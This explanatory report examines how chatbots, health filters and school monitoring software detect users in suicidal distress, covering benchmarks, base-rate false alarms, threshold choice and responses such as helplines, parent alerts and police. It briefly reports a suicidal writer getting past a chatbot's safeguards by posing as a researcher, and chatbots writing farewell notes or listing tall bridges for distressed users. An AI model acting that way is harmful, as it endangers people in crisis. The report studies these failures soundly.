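Body sensors may also be less informative than the face. In *Specific Behavioral Responses Rather Than Autonomic Responses*, researchers applied painful stimuli to people with intellectual and developmental disabilities and to a comparison group. In both groups, facial movement and pain ratings increased with the strength of the stimulus, but none of the autonomic measures, such as heart rate and sweating, was related to it. The study tested brief pain rather than stress, but it shows that signals from inside the body do not necessarily reflect what a person feels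 better than the face does.

### Do the constructionist objections apply to pain and fatigue?

There are good reasons to think constructionist objections apply less to pain than to anger. Pain usually has a more definite trigger, whose strength researchers can vary. The same core facial movements appear in infants, adults and people with severe dementia, who may no longer be able to use the word "pain".

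The argument is different for fatigue and a slowed voice. A program can measure speech rate without inferring an emotion from it, just as a thermometer can measure a fever without identifying the infection. Sometimes the sign itself matters. A driver whose eyelids keep closing cannot see the road, even if he says he feels alert.

Constructionists answer that pain is also an experience and depends on more than injury. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines it as sensory and emotional, and says that psychological and social factors influence it. Prkachin and Hammal cite an experiment in which people rated electric shocks as less painful after watching someone else tolerate them well. They also cite research showing that the core facial movements of pain occur in several clusters, and that a considerable share of participants show no visible sign of pain.

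Expressions of pain also overlap with other expressions. In *Pain and Disgust*, people in both states lowered their brows, tightened the muscles around their eyes, and wrinkled their nose or raised their upper lip. The two expressions differed mainly in other movements, such as opening the mouth in pain and raising the brows in disgust. Software can use such differences to tell expressions apart. One program that Prkachin and Hammal describe sorted expressions into pain, six emotions and neutral, and classified 84.5% of them correctly. However, the emotional expressions were posed, which probably made the task easier.

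People also differ in how much pain they show. *The Influence of Executive Functioning on Facial and Subjective Pain Responses* found that older adults with weaker self-control on a mental task showed more pain on their faces than those with average control, though they rated their pain about the same. Those with strong self-control showed less, so an observer might underestimate their pain. Dementia can weaken this kind of control, which may make facial assessment more sensitive in the patients who need it most but also makes a single threshold for everyone risky.

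The objection that a state has no consistent expression is much weaker for pain than for anger or fear. The objection to reverse inference still applies to all of these states, because a grimace can also come from disgust and a slow voice from a sleepless night. Nurses who see a grimace when they turn a patient have good reason to suspect pain if they know the patient has a broken hip. An app that detects slow speech in a stranger has much less context for interpreting it.

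## How do chatbots detect a user in distress, and how often do they miss?

The systems companies have built to detect distress in chatbot users mostly read text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all describe programs that examine conversations, and none of their descriptions mentions the user's face. People sometimes type things they hide from everyone around them. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who, before her death, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend.

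### How words differ from faces as evidence

Typing "I want to die" is a deliberate statement, and other speakers of the language understand the words in roughly the same way. Such a statement is also close to the self-reports that psychologists use to check interpretations of facial expressions. By contrast, people may scowl without knowing it, and a scowl could have many causes.

A chatbot can also ask what a user means by "I want to die." If he says he has just sent a rude email to his whole office, it was probably a figure of speech. If he says he has felt this way for weeks, his answer is probably better evidence of distress than an hour of video of his face would be.

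Inferring a state of mind from words is still a reverse inference. A chatbot can mistake exaggeration, jokes or song lyrics for distress, and it can miss people in danger who keep quiet. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) point out in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that some people avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts because they fear being sent to hospital against their will. They may deny having such thoughts even when asked directly.

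Many users express distress indirectly. Saltz and Leibowicz contrast explicit statements of suicidal thoughts with remarks about being a burden or feeling disconnected from others. According to one theory of suicide, these two experiences together can lead to a wish to die. But many people who feel like a burden are not suicidal, so a chatbot has good reason to ask about such a remark before drawing a conclusion.

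### The model, the classifier and the rules

Companies usually rely on several safeguards at once. One is the language model that writes the chatbot's replies. Its training has made certain replies more likely when a conversation contains signs of distress, but it doesn't run a separate test for distress. During training, Anthropic rewards its model Claude for answers that people prefer or that fit the company's idea of Claude's character. OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of distress in a conversation and to good and bad replies. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI uses these guides to train the model and to measure how well it does.

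Another safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that reads a message or a whole conversation and estimates whether it suggests a crisis. Developers typically set a threshold above which the program flags the text. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but produces more false alarms. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

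Anthropic's classifier is deliberately broad. The company's published protocol covers people who may be expressing suicidal thoughts, people asking how to help someone else, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm. So the classifier does not have to distinguish real disclosures from fiction, but some writers will see a helpline number they don't need.

Rules determine what happens after a detection. On Claude.ai, a banner appears with links to helplines. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner comes from the separate detection system, not from Claude, and does not reappear for about two hours. Google uses two levels of response, according to Jones Bell and Richardson's *An update on our mental health work* (2026). Its chatbot Gemini shows a "Help is available" panel when a user may need information about mental health. If the conversation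 suggests a possible suicide or self-harm crisis, Gemini offers a one-touch connection to a crisis line, which stays visible for the rest of the conversation.

Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, announced in December 2024 that a pop-up would direct users to a suicide helpline in certain cases where the company detected language about suicide or self-harm (Axios, *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*, 2024).

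A rule can also change which model answers. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that moves sensitive messages to a model better suited to them. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch happens message by message and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI first planned to use reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering and, it had found, follow safety guidelines more consistently. By October it was sending many of these messages to GPT-5 Instant instead, to reply faster.

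Some detections lead to human review. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes reviewers who decide whether to notify a person the user chose in advance. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) describes a dedicated AI system that searches teenagers' chats for references to self-harm, including subtle ones, and staff who then decide whether to alert a parent.

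In one published test, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. The test is cited in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an app company's review of published tests.

### An ambiguous conversation

An invented example shows how these safeguards can interact. On Monday, a woman tells a chatbot that her brother would have an easier life without her, then asks about train times. On Tuesday, in a new chat, she mentions that she has barely slept for weeks, then asks for help with a short story in which a character called Dana writes a last letter to her brother before ending her life. After reading the draft, she types, "lol, make it sound more like me."

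A classifier that reads one message at a time would find nothing alarming in the last message, though it might flag the story request, which mentions suicide. A classifier that reads all of Tuesday's chat could also connect the sleeplessness with the letter. Neither reads Monday's remark about the brother, which is arguably the most worrying part.

OpenAI has tried to close this gap with safety summaries. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes these as short factual notes about earlier signs of risk, kept for a limited time and used only when there is a serious safety concern. A note about Monday could change how ChatGPT handles Tuesday's request. But the system would have to write that note based on one indirect remark, followed by a question about trains. If it didn't flag the remark on Monday, it would have no note to connect with the letter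 on Tuesday.

On Claude.ai, the story alone should trigger the banner, because the classifier is also meant to flag fiction about suicide. The banner wouldn't show that the woman was at risk, and she could reasonably dismiss it as a response to Dana. If she wrote something more direct about herself within the next two hours, no second banner would appear, and the response would depend on Claude itself.

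Of these safeguards, only the model can ask her whether the letter is still about Dana. Her answer would help but might not settle the matter. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by a writer who, while suicidal, got past a chatbot's safeguards by telling it he was a student doing research. But most people who write sad stories are not in danger, and a chatbot that treated them all as patients would be useless to writers.

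The outcome also depends on each company's rules. A system that switches models for one message might use the more careful model for the story and return to the usual one for the request to "make it sound more like me". If the user were a teenager with a parent-supervised account, Meta's policy for ambiguous cases would favour alerting her parents. These outcomes follow from the companies' descriptions, and the products might behave differently.

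### How well do filters classify single messages?

The health technology company Verily has published some of the highest scores. In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested Verily's filter, a language model with detailed instructions. The filter first decides whether a message indicates a crisis and then assigns a type, such as suicide, psychosis, abuse or an eating disorder.

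They tested it on 1,800 messages written by language models, half of them about crises, and on 794 messages about suicide and self-harm from a dataset by the chip company NVIDIA. For comparison, they ran general-purpose safety filters from OpenAI and NVIDIA on both sets.

| Filter | Sensitivity, Verily's messages | Specificity, Verily's messages | Sensitivity, NVIDIA's messages | Specificity, NVIDIA's messages |
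| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verily | .990 | .992 | .982 | .859 |
| OpenAI | .419 | .999 | .882 | .899 |
| NVIDIA | .759 | .756 | .907 | .886 |

On Verily's own dataset, its filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the other messages. On an outside dataset, it missed very few crisis messages but flagged about one in seven harmless ones.

Much of this difference probably comes from the harmless messages in Verily's dataset, which were about things like appointments, insurance, test results and diet. Telling "I want to kill myself" from a question about a bill is easy, just as telling severely depressed patients from healthy volunteers is easier than screening the public. The harmless messages in NVIDIA's dataset came from a collection about suicide and self-harm, so they were probably more similar to real crisis messages.

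The crisis messages were also fairly plain. About 91% stated the risk explicitly, so a filter that missed every ambiguous message could still have reached a sensitivity of .91. Verily's filter missed only 9 messages in total, so it must have caught at least 71 of the roughly 80 ambiguous ones. But in one of Nelson and colleagues' examples of an ambiguous message, the writer is scared and "walking on eggshells" around a man, which is still easy to tell from a question about insurance.

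The first column makes the comparison with OpenAI's filter look more one-sided than it is. Verily's dataset included categories such as neglect and psychosis, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the general-purpose filters were not designed for all of them. OpenAI's filter caught 88% of NVIDIA's messages, which were only about suicide and self-harm. NVIDIA's filter may have had an advantage on those messages because the company had trained it on that dataset.

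Verily has an obvious interest in these results. Eight of the nine authors worked for the company and held shares in it, including both clinicians who labelled its dataset. Using a second dataset was a good check, but one of those clinicians and a colleague from outside the company relabelled it, changing about 7% of the labels.

### Jokes, slang and other languages

Single messages are hardest to classify when their literal wording doesn't match what the user means. "This printer makes me want to die" sounds alarming but carries very little risk, while "I've given the cat to my neighbour" could be either a practical arrangement or a preparation for death. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* describes a test in which a user mentioned wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave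 no crisis resources. In another test that Moen cites, GPT-4o listed tall bridges for someone who had just lost their job; neither the job loss nor the question about bridges is alarming alone.

Slang creates a different problem because it changes. Verily's dataset included "unalive", which people use partly to avoid the word "suicide". Developers can add such terms once they know them, but users will invent others, so Nelson and colleagues want test datasets to be updated.

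Their dataset was entirely in English. They expect language models to transfer well to other languages but did not test this. Saltz and Leibowicz also concentrated on English, and Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists detection across contexts and cultures among the industry's unsolved problems. Translating the dataset would only partly test this, because people in another culture may hint at suicide in ways that English speakers would not think to include.

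### A benchmark of messages and replies

In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2026), a team of academics and a mental health practitioner, tested both detection and response. They divided crises into six kinds: thoughts of suicide, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. They selected 2,252 messages from more than 239,000 in 12 public datasets.

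Four experts and three language models first labelled 206 of the messages. The model that agreed most closely with the experts, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, then labelled the other 2,046. Five models each replied to these messages three times. A language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists designed.

The models were mostly reliable when a user explicitly disclosed a crisis, but they handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly. They also often gave formulaic replies that did not fit the user's situation. gpt-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies much more often than gpt-5-nano and a DeepSeek model, which rarely did.

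gpt-4o-mini was the best of three models at matching the experts' crisis labels but one of the worst of five at replying. Recognising a crisis when asked to look for one is evidently a different skill from responding well to it in conversation.

The method may underestimate chatbots' problems with subtle messages. The model that scored the replies also received gpt-4o-mini's label for each message. If gpt-4o-mini missed a hint and labelled a message "no crisis", the scoring model might be less likely to penalise a chatbot that missed it too.

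### What changes over a long conversation?

Anthropic's own tests suggest that chatbots find it harder to respond well in longer conversations. In late 2025, its newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk. In conversations with several turns, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, up from 56% for the older Opus 4.1. The longer tests also used stricter criteria, such as whether the model asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so length alone may not explain the difference.

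Anthropic also tested whether its models could change course after a bad start. It gave them real conversations that older versions had sometimes handled badly and had them continue from the middle. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%.

OpenAI's figures for its 2026 update are harder to interpret because the company did not give the starting rates. It reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a 39% improvement across separate conversations. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%, and the second would still leave most of the difficult cases without a safe response.

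Zhang, Mohawk and colleagues (2026), in *MHDash*, show why overall accuracy can hide the most serious failures. Psychology experts labelled social media posts for risk, and the researchers then used GPT-4o to turn the posts into 1,000 ten-round conversations. Simple programs and advanced language models had similar overall accuracy but differed greatly on high-risk cases, and the gaps were larger in conversations where the signs of risk emerged gradually.

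Two programs can be equally accurate but miss very different numbers of high-risk conversations. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations are high-risk. One program misses one of them and misclassifies nine of the other 90. Another misses nine and misclassifies one of the other 90. Both are 90% accurate, but the second detects only one of the 10 high-risk conversations.

Some models in the study ranked conversations correctly from less to more severe but put them in the wrong risk categories. Developers may be able to fix this by moving the thresholds between categories. A model that gives severe cases the lowest scores needs a more fundamental change.

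### Three larger tests and who made them

VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots detect and respond to suicide risk. It comes from Spring Health, a company that provides mental health care and therefore has a stake in how people judge the safety of chatbots. Language models play users with different levels of suicide risk and different ways of disclosing it, and another language model scores the chatbot's replies. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) compared these scores with ratings by licensed clinicians. Corrected for chance, agreement was .77 among the clinicians and .81 between the scoring model and the clinicians' consensus, where 1 is perfect agreement.

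The second figure suggests that developers can use the model to score far more conversations than clinicians could read. It doesn't mean that the model was a better judge than a clinician, because a consensus removes some of the quirks of individual raters. The clinicians also found the simulated users generally realistic. In February 2026, Spring Health's *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* reported that the test had found shortcomings in chatbots' responses.

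Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* describes mPACT, a benchmark that the Seattle company mpathic published in May 2026. For it, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. The company tested six leading models, and almost all had trouble with subtler signs of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on the suicide role plays, and GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful replies.

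The models did worse on mpathic's separate test about eating disorders, where users may present dangerous habits as discipline or fitness. If a user clearly asks for a 500-calorie daily diet, a model trained to be helpful may simply provide one. The leading AI companies pay mpathic to improve how their models handle such conversations, so it has a commercial reason to find problems it can help fix, and perhaps also a reason not to embarrass its customers.

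The largest of the three tests is by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 conversations in which simulated users in crisis talked to chatbots. The test covered 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026 and measured 14 behaviours relevant to suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and gave Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic.

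Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* reports that newer models did much better than older ones with users in obvious crisis, and were far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. The invented story about Dana illustrates this problem. Such requests are also where a model is most likely to make the opposite mistake and refuse to help a writer.

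Transluce also found that newer models often combined good and bad behaviour in one reply, such as urging the user to seek support and then writing the farewell note. A test that only checked for a helpline number would count such a reply as a success. The study depended on companies it was evaluating, but their cooperation gave Transluce information about real use that outsiders rarely have.

Together these tests show clear progress since a 2025 study in which none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. The studies used different conversations and criteria, so their scores don't measure exactly how much chatbots have improved.

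### Did the chatbot miss the distress or mishandle it?

Most of these tests score what the chatbot wrote, so they can't always show what went wrong. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, partly blames poor detection for chatbots' help with farewell notes. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research that found that chatbots were good at spotting distress but tended to leave out referrals to help.

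Each can be true of some conversations, and each calls for a different remedy. A researcher could separately ask the model to rate the user's risk, then compare the rating with its original reply. If the rating is high but the model still wrote the note, a more sensitive detector would probably not help much.

The miss rate among real users is harder to measure because someone has to look for distress in conversations the system did not flag. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a classifier missed 2% of those messages, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 unflagged messages, on average, to find one miss.

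Researchers at Stanford studied the chat logs of people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. They found 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the chatbots responded to them inconsistently. These users were not typical, so the result does not establish how often chatbots miss distress among users in general.

### Judged risk and actual outcomes

These tests measure only how well the software agrees with the people who labelled the conversations. Verily's sensitivity of .990 means that its filter found 99% of the messages its clinicians considered crises. The two clinicians agreed almost perfectly on that dataset (Cohen's kappa of .99), another sign that the messages were easy to classify. Clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies to difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

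Clinicians are also poor at predicting what people will do. Nelson and colleagues themselves cite research in which clinicians did only slightly better than chance at detecting psychiatric crises. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide over the next couple of years. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues write that they "do not claim predictive validity" for their categories.

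Chatbots may have less information than clinicians. Saltz and Leibowicz identify past suicide attempts and self-harm as the most reliable signs of future risk, and most AI systems have no access to that history unless the user shares it. Agreement with clinicians is still a sensible standard for deciding when to offer support. But none of these tests would count it as a miss if a user asked only for help with a spreadsheet and attempted suicide that night.

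## How many distress alarms are false, and what follows an alarm?

Very few chatbot users write about suicide in a given week, so even an accurate filter can raise more false alarms than true ones. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

If a service has 10 million weekly users and the same rate applies, 15,000 of them show these signs and 9,985,000 do not. The table shows the results if filters sorted these users as accurately as they sorted the messages in Nelson and colleagues' tests.

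| Filter and test messages | Sensitivity, specificity | True alarms | People missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verily's filter, Verily's messages | .990, .992 | 14,850 | 150 | 79,880 | 16% |
| Verily's filter, NVIDIA's messages | .982, .859 | 14,730 | 270 | 1,407,885 | 1% |
| OpenAI's filter, Verily's messages | .419, .999 | 6,285 | 8,715 | 9,985 | 39% |

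In the first row, the filter is wrong about fewer than 1% of users, but five out of six alarms are false. This follows from Bayes's rule, as in the scowl example. The second row has about 96 false alarms for every true one. The third filter's alarms are correct more often because it raises so few, but it misses more than half of the people in crisis.

These percentages are also uncertain, because the margin of error for Verily's specificity of .992 runs from .984 to .996. Across that range, the share of correct alarms in the first row would vary from 9% to 27%.

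OpenAI makes the same general point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Nelson and colleagues concluded that even the best filters need human oversight because of false alarms.

### Counting messages instead of users

The calculation is a simplification because it applies 0.15%, the share of users over a week, to filters tested on single messages. OpenAI's estimate for messages was 0.05%. At that rate, about 6% of the first filter's alarms and about 0.3% of the second's would be correct.

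A per-message error rate can also understate how many people get a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flags 0.8% of harmless messages at random, about a third of users who send 50 harmless messages in a week will be flagged at least once. Real mistakes would probably cluster among people who write about dark subjects, such as crime novelists, so fewer users would get a false alarm but some would get many.

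### Choosing the threshold

Whoever sets a filter's threshold has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one crisis. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe an unusually explicit way to decide this. Their program, Crisis Message Detector 1 (CMD-1), reads messages that patients send to Cerebral, an American online mental health company.

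The team asked six people how many false alarms they would be willing to review to avoid missing one real crisis. After discussing the answers, they settled on 20. If the program's probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is then

1 ÷ (1 + 20) = 4.8%

Among messages with that probability, there are 20 harmless ones for every crisis, so flagging them all is as bad as flagging none. They used a lower threshold of 1%, presumably because the program's probabilities were somewhat inaccurate.

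Swaminathan says in Stanford HAI's *Using NLP to Detect Mental Health Crises* (2024) that a model's users should choose its threshold, rather than the people who build it. In this case the users were the clinical teams. The six people surveyed also included business leaders and data scientists, so the clinicians did not decide alone.

In October 2022, the program CMD-1 processed 102,471 messages from patients, about 0.55% of which were crisis messages. It flagged 97.5% of the crisis messages, and 66% of its alarms were correct. That 66% seems too high given the program's reported specificity of 97%. If CMD-1 had wrongly flagged 3% of the non-crisis messages, only about 15% of its alarms would have been correct.

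The 97% covers only the messages that passed a simple filter, which discarded every message that contained none of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness". The filter removed about 90% of the messages and raised the share of crises among the rest to 5.4%, which made the second step much easier.

Two other features of the study probably improved CMD-1's results. The researchers counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help" as crises, which made it easier for an alarm to be correct. They also assumed that a message was harmless if CMD-1 had not flagged it and no staff member had reported it, so they may have overlooked some misses.

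CMD-1's measured specificity depends heavily on which harmless messages are used to test it. In an earlier test, many of these messages came from patients in the week before a crisis, and specificity was only 12%.

In daily use, CMD-1 raised about 27 alarms a day, about nine of them false. Crisis specialists read every message it flagged, typically within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending it. Before CMD-1, the average response took over nine hours. A false alarm took about a minute of a specialist's time, and the patient had already sent the message to the company. The study did not measure whether the faster response prevented any suicide attempts.

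### How well can anyone predict suicide?

A correct alarm in these examples means that someone has written about suicide, not that they will attempt it, which is much harder to predict. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies that tried to predict suicide or self-harm serious enough for hospital treatment, mostly from health records.

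In studies that followed a whole group of people, the algorithms identified 45% of those who later died by suicide and correctly cleared 95% of those who did not. Only about 6% of the people they classed as high risk died by suicide. For self-harm, the figure was 17%. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* reports similar accuracy for self-injury without suicidal intent, with 51% of cases identified and 96% of non-cases correctly cleared.

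Sensitivity was higher in some studies because of how researchers chose the participants. For self-harm, it averaged 82% when researchers compared people who had harmed themselves with a separately selected group who had not, but 46% when they followed whole groups. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

Doctors summarise a test's strength with the positive likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity). It is the number by which a positive result multiplies the odds. For these algorithms it was at most about 10, and what that achieves depends on the starting point:

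| Outcome within a year | Chance before the alarm | Chance after the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Suicide, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% |
| More self-harm, after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% |

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are no better than older questionnaires and are too inaccurate to screen people or to decide who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering them all aftercare.

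There is a reasonable case for using weak predictions to allocate low-cost help. In one study, the 5% of patients with the highest risk scores accounted for 48% of suicides over the next 90 days. A simulation found that contacting and following up high-risk people could be cost-effective even if the test caught only 17% of cases, provided its specificity was 95%. Spittal and colleagues object that most people who need help would score below the threshold and not receive it.

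Chatbot filters could predict suicide better than an algorithm that reads old hospital records, because a user may have just described a plan to the chatbot. However, the filter tests included no follow-up over time to check this.

### How sure does an alarm have to be?

The reasoning behind CMD-1's threshold applies to any response. A response is worthwhile on balance if the chance that the person needs it is greater than

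harm of an unneeded response ÷ (harm of an unneeded response + benefit of a needed one)

The ratios in the next table are invented, and people will disagree about them. The last two columns apply the ratios to filters whose alarms are correct 16% and 1% of the time.

| Response | Benefit if needed, compared with harm if not | Chance required | Worthwhile at 16%? | Worthwhile at 1%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
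| Show a helpline number | 500 times as large | 0.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Have a trained person read the conversation | 20 times as large | 4.8% | Yes | No |
| Alert a parent | 4 times as large | 20% | No | No |
| Send the police | Equal | 50% | No | No |

Sending the police on the better filter's alarms alone makes sense only if a needed visit does over five times as much good as an unneeded one does harm. With the weaker filter, a needed visit would have to do about 96 times as much good. The police would make almost 80,000 unneeded visits a week with the better filter and 1.4 million with the weaker one.

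Even a correct alarm may not benefit the person in distress. A response that rarely helps the people who need it is harder to justify, however accurately the system detects distress.

### Helpline messages and human reviewers

Pointing a user to a helpline, as Gemini and Claude.ai do, is about the mildest response, because anyone who doesn't need it can ignore it.

The response is less mild if the chatbot also ends the conversation, which Saltz and Leibowicz argue can amount to abandoning someone in a crisis. They also cite research on teenagers with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where a clinician personally introduces the patient to the next clinician, worked much better than an electronic referral. A phone number on a screen is closer to the electronic referral, so it may help only a little even when the alarm is correct.

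Human review can make a stronger response easier to justify by removing false alarms. Suppose reviewers confirm 90% of the true alarms and dismiss 95% of the false ones. The share of alarms that are correct would rise from 16% to 77% with the better filter, but from 1% to only 16% with the weaker one. This assumes that reviewers don't tend to make the same mistakes as the filter, which may not hold for jokes and fiction that people also find ambiguous.

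If each alarm takes two minutes to review and reviewers work 40 hours a week, the better filter would require about 80 reviewers and the weaker one almost 1,200. These reviewers would also read the private conversations of many users who were never in danger.

### What schools do with alarms

Many American schools use software that searches what students write for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 companies that sell it. Twelve said they monitored students around the clock outside school. Ten said they used AI to flag activity, but only six mentioned a team of people who checked the results. Two said their own staff could respond to a crisis, including by contacting the police.

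Gaggle, one of the best-known companies, monitors about 6 million students in roughly 1,500 school districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, a Seattle Times and Associated Press investigation (Bryan and Lurye, 2025). Its software sends a screenshot of anything worrying to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think it may be serious. If they see imminent danger, they phone school officials. In rare cases when nobody answers, they may ask the police to check on the student.

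*Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) reports figures that the Associated Press obtained from one school district, in Lawrence, Kansas. Gaggle sent the district more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months, and school officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. Over 200 came from homework. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

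If Gaggle's reviewers had checked these alerts first, as the company describes, most of the alerts that passed human review were false alarms. But the figures include alerts about nudity and violence as well as distress, so they don't show how accurate the suicide alerts were. Officials also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

In the Vancouver, Washington, school district, Gaggle sent alerts about nearly 2,200 students in one year, or about 10% of enrolment. At one arts school, it sent alerts about roughly one in four students. The effect of an alert on a student depended on the adult who received it. One counsellor told reporters that even a less serious alert gave her a chance to meet a student she didn't know. In such cases a false alarm may do little harm and perhaps some good.

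Storing the writing that triggers alerts also puts students' privacy at risk. When reporters requested records about the software, the Vancouver district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents with the names still on them. Students had written about depression, addiction and eating disorders. The exposed documents could have included writing by students whose alerts were false.

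### Telling a parent or a chosen contact

An alert can tell parents something urgent that their child has not told them. Burke (2025), in *Exploring Parents’ Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, cites studies in which 35% to 43% of young people with a history of suicidal thoughts or self-injury had never told their parents. Burke surveyed 217 parents who had recently received a suicide alert from MMGuardian, an app that monitors children's phones. About 32% said they first learned of a possible risk from the alert, and 72% said the alert had brought them closer to their child.

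These results are encouraging but one-sided. The survey excluded parents who were not at all concerned after reading the alert, and those parents are the most likely to have received a false alarm. It also asked parents rather than children whether parent and child had become closer, and a child whose parents have been reading their messages may feel differently.

Some children's families contribute to their distress, so an alert can do serious harm even if the software is right that the student is in distress. In Durham, North Carolina, an advocate told the school board about a student whose unsupportive family had learned from a Gaggle alert about self-harm that the student was LGBTQ+. The board stopped using Gaggle in 2023. In Vancouver, the released documents potentially outed at least six students to school officials.

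Letting users choose the contact, as ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature does, avoids some of this harm. A user can pick an aunt or a friend instead of a parent, and accepts in advance that an alarm may be false. This system can't help people who have nobody to name.

### Police and forced hospitalisation

When Saltz and Leibowicz wrote their primer in early 2026, they knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police. OpenAI had said it might report threats against other people but was not reporting self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. Some crisis hotlines call the police if they think a caller is in imminent danger. People who have been suicidal told Saltz and Leibowicz that such interventions can be fraught, especially for minorities who face a higher risk of police violence.

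School alarms have led to forced hospitalisation. In Polk County, Florida, officers said nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 cases under a state law that lets the authorities hold people for a mental health examination against their will. That is about one case for every seven alerts. The figures don't show how many of the 72 students were in real danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging.

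A false alarm about violence can do a lot of harm when the response is severe. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had teased her by calling her Mexican replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. Her mother said she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. A state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which gave them little chance to consider the context. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the joke as a "teachable moment".

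### Does monitoring save lives?

Gaggle has claimed in its marketing that it saved 5,790 students' lives between 2018 and 2023. The digital rights group EFF points out that the company devised the measure itself. Counting alerts that seemed serious cannot establish how many lives the software saved, because many of those students would have survived without it. Researchers need to compare similar students with and without monitoring to estimate the number of lives saved.

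*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* attempts a comparison of this kind for a rival product. The comparison is between 65 American counties where schools consistently used Beacon and 1,236 other counties. Youth suicide rates in the two groups were similar before the pandemic, but in 2021 and 2022 the average rate was 26.4% lower in the Beacon counties. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for region and demographics.

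This is the most direct evidence of benefit, but only weak evidence that Beacon caused the difference. Schools that paid for Beacon may also have hired counsellors or reopened sooner. The size of the difference also raises doubt. If Beacon covered half of the young people in a county, it would have had to prevent more than half of the suicides among them to lower the county's rate by 26.4% on its own. The researchers say their study supports only limited conclusions about cause.

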